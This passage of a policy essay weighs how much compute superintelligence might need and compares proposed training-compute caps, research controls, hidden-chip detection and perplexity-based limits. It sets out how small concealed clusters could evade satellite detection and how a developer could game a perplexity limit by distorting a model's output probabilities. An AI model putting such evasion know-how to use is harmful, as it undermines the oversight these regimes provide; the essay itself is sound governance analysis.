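The weakest step is the factor of 100, which Byrnes said he was stating without justification. The emulators make a large reduction in compute believable, but they don't show how large it would be for a learning algorithm that nobody has written.

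He also pointed out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models, which he could not explain. Byrnes did not think the explanation mattered much for governing AGI, but it matters a great deal for a cap on training compute. With the brain's ratio, a system that runs at 10^14 FLOP per second would take 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth of MIRI's limit. The same system would take around 10^30 FLOP with the language model's ratio, which is probably more than anyone can afford this decade.

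### Attempts to find the minimum

Yudkowsky once suggested that human ingenuity might produce software that runs AGI on a 1995 home computer, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work. He thought a superintelligence could get AGI to run on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts the claim about the 286 because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

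Chess suggests that some intellectual work needs surprisingly little computation. Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play better than any person, and that nobody knows how much more effectively people use their brains for science than for chess. But his comparison covers the computation needed to run a program, not to train it. AlphaStar needed roughly as much computation to run as a honeybee's brain, by Cotra's estimate, and DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train it.

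Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much training could improve. The note, which Forethought calls rough, assumes that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train and that each FLOP would be about as useful as one in a human brain. Since a human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, matching the brain's efficiency would cut training compute by five orders of magnitude.

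The note then argues that AI could become much more efficient than the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and they often learn from poor material. Evolution also had to build brains from living cells, by blind search. For these reasons, Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve. By comparison, GATE's default limit on software progress is five orders of magnitude.

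The assumption that GPT-6 would be trained with 10^29 FLOP was far too high. That is about 25 times what the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records could deliver in 90 days. A lower figure would reduce the room for improvement but not change the implied minimum, which is four to ten orders of magnitude below the compute of a human lifetime.

| Estimate | Training compute for roughly human-level AI, in FLOP | Time on one H100 at full speed |
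|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, with Carlsmith's central figure | 10^24 | 32 years |
| Byrnes's figures for a brain-like method | About 10^21 | 12 days |
| Forethought, least room for improvement | 10^20 | 28 hours |
| Forethought, midpoint | 10^17 | Under 2 minutes |
| Forethought, most room for improvement | 10^14 | A tenth of a second |

The last two rows are implausible as forecasts, because the image classifier ResNet-152 took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a hundred times the midpoint. Forethought was estimating a physical limit and set aside whether anyone would reach it, so the rows mostly show how little anyone knows about where that limit is.

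The Chinchilla law gives some support to the argument that AI could become far more efficient than the brain. The law favours increasing size and data together, but a brain has at least 10^14 synapses and only a billion seconds of experience, so by that standard it looks much too large for the amount it learns from. In Forethought's November 2026 podcast, James Tillman doubted an estimate of AI's potential efficiency that rests on this law. The estimate implies that the ideal learner would have a brain the size of a honeybee's and would study for a million years.

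A honeybee has about a billion synapses. If computation is proportional to synapses multiplied by time, this learner would do between a thirtieth and a third as much computation as a person does in a lifetime. But the Chinchilla constants come from transformers learning to predict text, and they fit people badly. Under the law, a model that read only 330 million words would have an excess error of at least 1.5 nats, however large it was, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. If a person can learn to reason well from that much language, the law does not describe how people learn, and there is little reason to trust what it implies about the best possible brain.

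### The case against a sudden change

The last six years give limited support to the idea that a new method will soon replace the current one. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander identified only two breaks from trend in the history of AI. The size of training runs began to follow a new trend around 2010, and the length of tasks AI can complete did so around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning at inference time. He did not think the second break was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods cut pretraining compute by about a factor of ten, and Byrnes's figures require a further cut of at least a factor of a thousand.

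Six years without a revolutionary new method is weak evidence about the next ten, especially since companies had little reason to look for alternatives while scaling worked. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or researchers would find something better. Alexander gave him some credit for this and thinks the first is now happening.

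A more serious problem for Byrnes's argument is that new methods have tended to come from having more compute. Carl Shulman, one of the researchers Alexander quoted in 2022, argued that researchers usually develop a new approach once they have enough computing power to experiment with it. Mark Xu added that every algorithm has a range of compute over which it keeps improving, and that new algorithms mainly extend this range, so old and new ones perform about equally well with little compute. Transformers fit this description because their compute savings depend on scale. If the next method is similar, it will make large training runs much more powerful but do little for someone with a gaming PC.

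Computer chess shows why past savings in compute do not settle how much a new method could save. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. The modern program could have won with about a fiftieth of the computing power, an average saving of only about 1.2-fold a year. But he also noted that 1995 software could hardly reach the standard of 2015 with any amount of computing power. The saving from a new method can therefore look modest on tasks that older methods could already do, but enormous on tasks they could not, such as achieving superintelligence.

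The next method might also need more compute than the present one. Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents make this point, and there is precedent for it. Moravec's forecast was too early because deep learning needed vast amounts of training that he had not counted. Yudkowsky answered that training compute should lie somewhere between the amount used by evolution and the amount a brain uses during childhood, and that better methods would bring it closer to the childhood amount. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on the kind of biological comparison he tells others to avoid.

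*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes Yudkowsky's belief that biology is inefficient. It argues that cells are close to the best achievable energy trade-offs, and that neural networks trained with 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, about as much as a brain uses in 30 years, already have much of human ability. If so, current methods use compute nearly as efficiently as the brain, and copying the brain would save little. However, a brain could use very little energy per operation and still need far more operations to learn than a better algorithm would.

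### Finding and testing a new method

Discovering the method also takes compute. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed number of chips. The two main obstacles they found were that the chips limit how many experiments researchers can run at once and that each new generation of AI might take months to train. They concluded that both would slow progress but might not stop it, since better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

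Byrnes guesses that going from a new kind of AI that seems unimpressive to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the scenario *AI 2027* has for the same step. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* replied that a new method would probably work first on a very large cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would have used far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Most AI methods have become more efficient this way, and the earlier system would give governments some warning. However, a strict cap on training compute would rule out that large first version, so the method could emerge only from smaller runs, if it emerged at all.

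Byrnes had to explain why such a valuable method would remain undiscovered. He conceded that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gave a few examples of inventions that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases. He also compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

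That result is consistent with his point about hidden ideas, since the proof took more than a century and a half to find. But it weakens his expectation that language models would be just another helpful research tool, like search engines or programming libraries. If AI can find proofs that mathematicians missed for generations, it may also find learning algorithms that AI researchers have missed. Learning algorithms are harder to check, though, because a computer can verify a proof line by line, while nobody knows how well a training method works at scale until they have used it at scale.

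Continual learning is one change that would bring AI closer to Byrnes's picture. A system that learned this way would keep updating its parameters from experience as it worked, whereas a language model's parameters mostly stay fixed after training. People learn continually, and Byrnes gives the example of someone who learns to operate an unfamiliar robot competently within hours, without anyone running a research project first. He thinks a single AGI design could learn any job this way.

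A system that keeps learning while in use might need less initial training, because it would not have to prepare for every job in advance. In an article for Forethought, Davidson considered a related objection, that today's data-hungry algorithms would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. He doubted that this would prevent an intelligence explosion. Neither argument includes an estimate of the compute saved. With continual learning, some training would also happen during use, so the initial training run might be only a small part of the computation that made the system capable.

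### What this does to the lower bound

People can learn from so little text that present methods must use data far less efficiently than is possible. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect the compute requirement to fall in ways that present trends don't capture, and the opposing arguments don't establish an amount of compute below which superintelligence is impossible. The brain's compute isn't such a minimum, because a better algorithm might do the same work with fewer operations. Physical limits don't provide a useful minimum either, because estimates go as low as the number of operations a single chip could perform in a fraction of a second.

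The probabilities in this literature depend on assumptions, so they are easy to misread as forecasts. Byrnes's 75% for a gaming PC being enough is for running an AGI rather than training one, and he assumes that someone has already found and refined the algorithm. His earlier figure of more than 25% for cheap training also depended on assumptions he did not fully hold. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away, and added that nobody really knows. Yudkowsky gave no probability distribution for the compute requirement because he argued that nobody had the information to produce one.

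A regulator can accept that 10^21 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence, but cannot reliably judge whether it will be enough in 2030, in 2050 or ever.

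## Ways to set a limit when the requirement is unknown

A government that wants to prevent superintelligence has to choose a compute limit without knowing how much compute would be dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI through its hardware. Four of them would make training illegal above a specific amount of compute. The limit is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

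### Where the proposed caps come from

Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with less compute to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because they want a buffer against better algorithms. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance. A run at 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI.

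*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) takes its figure of 10^25 from existing regulatory proposals, where it is an initial ceiling and developers who cross it face closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as a prohibition. But regulators picked it to select models for review, which is no particular reason to stop training there.

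*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. The plan's aim is a reason to have a cap, but it doesn't determine the number. If the compute needed for superintelligence fell threefold a year, it would be about 3.5 billion times lower after 20 years. A fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP could then prevent superintelligence for the full period on its own only if the initial requirement were above about 3.5 × 10^36 FLOP. The plan also limits processing speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, at which a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about three years.

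Miotti had earlier helped write a much stricter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It bans systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires governments to review the figure at least once a year, because dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve. The limit he proposed later was a thousand times higher, even though the compute needed for any given capability was falling. The draft treaty's limit is probably lower partly because it also prohibits human-level AI.

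The physicist Anthony Aguirre also proposes an initial training cap of 10^27 FLOP, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He chose that number because no developer had used that much compute when he wrote, and he says a larger or smaller one might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute. Of the four proposals, his is the closest to a cap aimed only at superintelligence. He thinks it would probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but he doubts that anything except a quite low cap would prevent dangerous human-level AI. He would control human-level AI through licensing and strict developer liability for the harm it causes. He also proposes limiting the compute used to run a system to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. This limit covers some of the inference compute that a training cap leaves out.

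Scher's team and Aguirre both based their limits on the models of their day, but the limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre set his above the largest training run, while Scher's team set theirs a little below DeepSeek-V3's training compute. They disagree about how much risk to accept and which systems to permit, and a better count of existing models' FLOP would not settle that.

Numerical limits are common in arms control, as Scher and colleagues point out. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what its members already had, which forced them to scrap dozens of large warships. But unlike a limit on explosive yield, a fixed compute limit would become less strict over time, because 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model in 2030 than it did in 2025.

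### How likely each cap is to be too high

A probability distribution gives some idea of how much the choice of cap matters. Barnett's 2023 estimate for transformative AI, which he reached partly through scaling laws, works well as an illustration. It is centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the requirement is below a cap C is:

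Φ((log₁₀ C − 32) / 3)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the expression in brackets is −8/3, so the cap is 2.67 standard deviations below the centre. The chance that transformative AI needs less training compute than the cap is about 0.4%.

If the requirement falls a thousandfold, the centre moves down to 10^29. The table also gives results for a centre a thousand times higher than Barnett's and one a million times lower.

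| Cap, in FLOP | Centre at 10^35 | Centre at 10^32 (Barnett) | Centre at 10^29 (after a thousandfold fall) | Centre at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 5% | 25% |
| 10^25 | 0.04% | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 10^26 | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 10^27 | 0.4% | 5% | 25% | 63% |

The odds depend as much on the centre of the distribution as on the cap. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP changes them exactly as much as lowering the centre from 10^32 to 10^29. One of Barnett's critics thought 10^29 was a reasonable guess, so their estimates of the risk under a 10^24 cap would differ by more than a factor of ten.

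The thousandfold fall may also have happened already. Barnett's estimate was for the algorithms of 2023. If the requirement has since fallen tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, it was a thousand times lower by 2026. At threefold a year, the same drop would take a little over six years, until around 2030.

The lowest probabilities are the least trustworthy because they depend on the far tail of the curve. With a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude instead of three, the probability for a 10^24 FLOP cap rises from 0.4% to 2.3%. Evidence from existing models, however, suggests lower probabilities. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model did not transform the economy. This makes the last column hard to believe, though xAI may not have used the best methods available.

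None of this is a forecast for superintelligence, which should need at least as much compute as transformative AI. If the centre were right, the chances for superintelligence would therefore be lower than those in the table. How much lower depends on how much more compute superintelligence needs, which nobody has measured.

### The costs of being wrong

Setting the cap too high permits the superintelligence it was meant to prevent, but setting it too low deprives people of useful AI. MIRI acknowledges that a low threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of their proposed agreement, including losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, the risk that inspections leak sensitive information, and some new opportunities for authoritarian governments.

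Existing models would stay in use, so the main loss would be the benefits of future systems. The agreement could also permit larger runs for specific purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. But the lost benefits could still be large. In 2026, AI found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, and a 10^24 cap agreed in 2025 would probably have delayed those proofs.

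In the table, raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP increases the chance of permitting transformative AI by about four percentage points if the centre is 10^32 FLOP, and by about 20 points if it is 10^29. Suppose, for illustration, that the same figures applied to superintelligence. The higher cap would then be worthwhile only if the systems it allowed were worth at least 4% of the loss from superintelligence in the first case, or 20% in the second.

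Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will think no product is worth that risk, while someone who thinks it would probably be manageable might accept the higher cap or want no cap at all. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A narrower estimate of the compute requirement would change the percentages but not resolve this disagreement.

Governments can also correct a cap that is too low more easily than one that is too high. They can raise a low cap, and developers can then train the systems it blocked a few years late, but governments may find out that a cap was too high only after someone has built a superintelligence. This is a strong argument for starting low, provided that governments will agree to a low cap and can enforce it.

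MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". The comparison works for people who are sure the cliff exists, but many opponents of a cap are not. Unlike a stopped car, a fixed cap also becomes less safe each year as the compute requirement falls towards it, a difficulty that MIRI recognises elsewhere but the comparison leaves out.

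### A low cap with controls on research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs, for three reasons. First, the compute needed for a given capability falls steadily, by a factor of three each year by their estimate, so ordinary computers would eventually be enough. Second, a single invention can cut the compute needed suddenly and with little warning. The transformer alone provided roughly two years' worth of progress. Third, a method outside deep learning might need far less compute than anything in use today.

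MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement says the research covered would include methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply cut the compute needed to train it, more efficient AI chips, and techniques for training one model across many scattered sites. An international technical body would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

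Inspectors would also use the permitted training runs to look for secret research. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to hand over the code and give supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. A new method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

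MIRI calls the plan a gamble. It assumes that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. It also assumes that secret research won't reduce the compute needed to 10^22 FLOP, since runs below that size need no approval. The second threshold is a hundredth of the first, so if secret research cut the compute needed a hundredfold, an unmonitored run could do what a run at the legal maximum could do with the old methods.

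If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a hundredfold improvement takes a little over four years. If research controls slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, it would take almost 18. Such controls could therefore do more to extend how long a low cap stays effective than any plausible lowering of the cap. The cap alone would provide some of this slowdown, because many past improvements saved the most compute in large runs, which a low cap would prohibit.

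It is much less clear that the controls would work. Scher and colleagues think they could work, because only thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But people can test many algorithmic ideas on a few chips that no inspector will ever see. Better training data can also lower the compute requirement, and MIRI expects its agreement to limit such improvements only partly.

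Automated research is a bigger problem. MIRI warned in 2025 that restrictions on research would be harder to verify if AI systems able to do AI research became widespread. A government that can interview 10,000 researchers has no way to interview copies of a model running on someone's private computers. The agreement lets people keep using models from before it began, so its chance of success depends partly on how good those models are at AI research when governments sign.

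### Finding hidden chips

A low cap is also harder to enforce, because a forbidden run needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at known facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding undeclared facilities. They conclude that finding undeclared facilities is the task most likely to fail as the cap falls.

The other two are more robust. Inspectors can monitor every chip in a known facility and, as a last resort, cut the power. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, so governments could track the production of new chips or even halt it. But they would still have to find the chips that people already own.

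Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a building covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers like those that normally serve much larger buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

A violator willing to wait a year would need fairly few chips to break each cap. The table assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

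| Cap, in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in one year | What the facility would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | A shipping container |
| 10^25 | 800 | A commercial building with ordinary cooling |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | Close to the smallest site that satellites reliably detect |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | A large data centre, hard to conceal |

Electricity records don't solve the problem. Earlier research estimated that the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings use a similar amount. A load of 10 megawatts stands out more, but bitcoin miners, factories and large hospitals also use that much around the clock.

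Even a high cap could not be enforced perfectly. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If one group had all of these and each were as fast as an H100, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. That is an extreme case, since hiding even 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult.

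The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially with help from informants. The evidence shows that detection gets much harder as facilities shrink, but not where it becomes impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten also left consumer chips out of their analysis, which would matter more under a low cap.

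MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP while accepting that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters of 16 H100s, the size above which its agreement requires monitoring. It gave ease of monitoring little weight, which is consistent with its view of the risks, since a cap of 10^27 FLOP that everyone obeys does no good if 10^26 is enough. But as the compute requirement falls, any safe cap will move towards sizes that inspectors can't detect, so starting low shortens the time in which enforcement is feasible.

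### A higher cap that governments revise

Another approach is to start with a higher cap and lower it as algorithms improve. Aguirre describes his cap of 10^27 as "adjustable as appropriate", and an appendix to Keep the Future Human proposes letting an agency lower it if algorithms improve or raise it if larger systems prove safe. He concedes that if compute needs fall about 2.5-fold a year, as one study found for image recognition, a limit on computation would not be useful for long.

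The regulator would need a rule for deciding when to lower the cap and by how much. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing new models on a broad range of tasks and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP matched one that took 10^26, the regulator would cut the cap tenfold. Because the tests are imprecise, the cap would also need a substantial safety margin.

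This rule adjusts the cap using real evidence and doesn't require anyone to predict the rate of progress. But it measures how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities, which may differ from how quickly the requirement for superintelligence falls. It also corrects the cap only after progress has happened. If the requirement falls tenfold a year and governments review the cap annually, the cap must start each year at least ten times lower than the requirement. At sixtyfold a year, the fastest of the headline estimates, it must start at least sixty times lower. Most importantly, somebody still has to choose the starting figure. If 10^27 was a hundred times too high on the first day, the cap will still be too high by the same factor after it is cut in step with progress.

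Revisions also need political agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues offer the EU as a model, because the European Commission can update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with only the United States and China as members, so either country could block a lasting cut and the old, higher threshold would return. A safer rule would keep an emergency reduction in force until both countries agreed to remove it.

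Lowering a cap doesn't remove the hardware that people bought while it was higher. A cluster that can reach 10^27 FLOP in a year can reach 10^24 in about nine hours. Inspectors could no longer rely on the length of a run to detect it, so they would have to know about every such cluster and monitor its use. A lower cap also doesn't remove models that developers trained under the old one, and others could use those models' outputs to train strong models with less compute.

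### A cap tied to the largest existing run

A regulator could also set the cap at the compute used in the largest training run completed so far, without estimating the requirement. This would permit runs as large as those behind existing systems. If the largest run hasn't produced superintelligence, that much compute is not enough with the methods its developer used.

The weakness is that some other developer may already have better methods, and everyone will have better ones later. In the earlier example, superintelligence needs 10^29 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year. A cap fixed at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then fail in a little under five years. If the cap instead rose fivefold a year with the frontier, the gap would shrink 15-fold a year and the cap would fail in about two years.

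A moving cap is therefore worse than a fixed one for preventing superintelligence. It might still help prevent sudden jumps, since no developer could go far beyond what others had already tried. But before the rule took effect, each company would have an incentive to do one very large run, however wasteful, to raise the baseline. The regulator would also need to know the true record, and the leading American companies mostly keep their training compute secret.

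MIRI considered a stricter version that would keep anyone from training a model more capable than those that already exist. Someone worried about unemployment might want this, because even small improvements could eliminate jobs. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, which it hopes would require capabilities well above today's. Because it doesn't know how far above today's level the danger begins, it still recommends staying below the frontier. It would therefore cap training compute at a fraction of the largest run, so that a new model could match existing ones only after algorithms improved enough to make up the difference.

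### Compute as a trigger for scrutiny

The uncertainty does less damage when crossing a threshold triggers a review instead of a ban. Heim and Koessler recommended this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and several proposals work this way. The campaign group ControlAI wants developers to obtain a licence before training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and they would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks to get one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews recent treaty proposals, also recommends a compute threshold above which development must meet additional requirements.

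A regulator can choose a compute threshold for examining models without knowing how much compute superintelligence requires. If the threshold is ten times too low, officials examine some harmless models. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, a manageable number for a well-funded agency. If the threshold is too high, officials miss some models they should have examined, and they can lower it when they find out.

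Scrutiny prevents superintelligence only if reviewers can recognise the danger before training ends and have the power to stop the run. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre warns that once a company has spent a fortune on a system, the company will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objects to relying on compute at all. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She also noted that newer small models often outperform older large ones.

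The evidence since then mostly supports her. OpenAI's o1 outperformed GPT-4.5 with far less pretraining, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute to train than Grok 4 did in 2025. Her argument is more damaging to a cap meant to stop only superintelligence than to the thresholds she was criticising, because a cap has no later stage at which someone could correct a bad prediction. It is less damaging to MIRI's position, because MIRI agrees that the relationship between compute and capability is loose and concludes that the limit should be low enough to allow for it.

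Three of the four proposals combine a ban with a review. Scher and colleagues would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbid those above 10^24. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans would require licensing or reporting above 10^25 FLOP and cap runs at 10^27. The lower threshold makes the upper one less of a guess, because regulators can watch what developers achieve between the two. If models in that range improve unexpectedly fast, governments have a reason to lower the cap before anyone reaches it.

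### Limiting measured capability instead

Constantin reported that on November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed a limit that doesn't depend on compute. They suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each one. They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, a long-standing measure of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had recommended for comparing models. Constantin also reported that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

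A perplexity limit would solve one of the main problems with a compute cap, because it catches improvements in pretraining algorithms that a FLOP count misses. It also catches improvements in data, as long as the data lowers perplexity on the test text.

A limit on perplexity also partly avoids MIRI's objection that people learn what a model can do only after training it. Developers already use scaling laws to forecast prediction error from smaller runs, and they can measure it during training, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit. They can't do that nearly as reliably with an ability such as designing a weapon or doing AI research.

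In his reply for Anthropic on December 4, Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, o1 is much more capable than GPT-4o despite having almost the same pretraining loss. A limit that both models barely met would not have restricted the reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that made o1 more capable.

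In the same reply, Kaplan warned that such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which would probably become the main way to improve a model without breaking the rules. Perplexity would then be even less informative. Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is, and it might be able to distort the model's output probabilities without making the model less useful. A compute cap also has loopholes, but a developer can't change how much electricity a finished training run used.

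Combining perplexity with tests of the finished model would catch more of what reinforcement learning adds. Developers would still face the familiar problems of testing and would have to agree on which scores were acceptable. Staged limits of the kind Constantin described could make agreement easier by replacing one permanent threshold with a series of smaller decisions, though someone would have to judge at each stage whether the safeguards were good enough for the next.

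Checking compliance with a perplexity limit would be harder than with a compute limit. Inspectors can estimate how much training a data centre could do by looking at its chips and electricity use, but to measure perplexity they need access to the model and the probabilities it assigns to each token. A company that signed the agreement could provide this access, but a group training in secret would not, so governments would still have to look for its chips.
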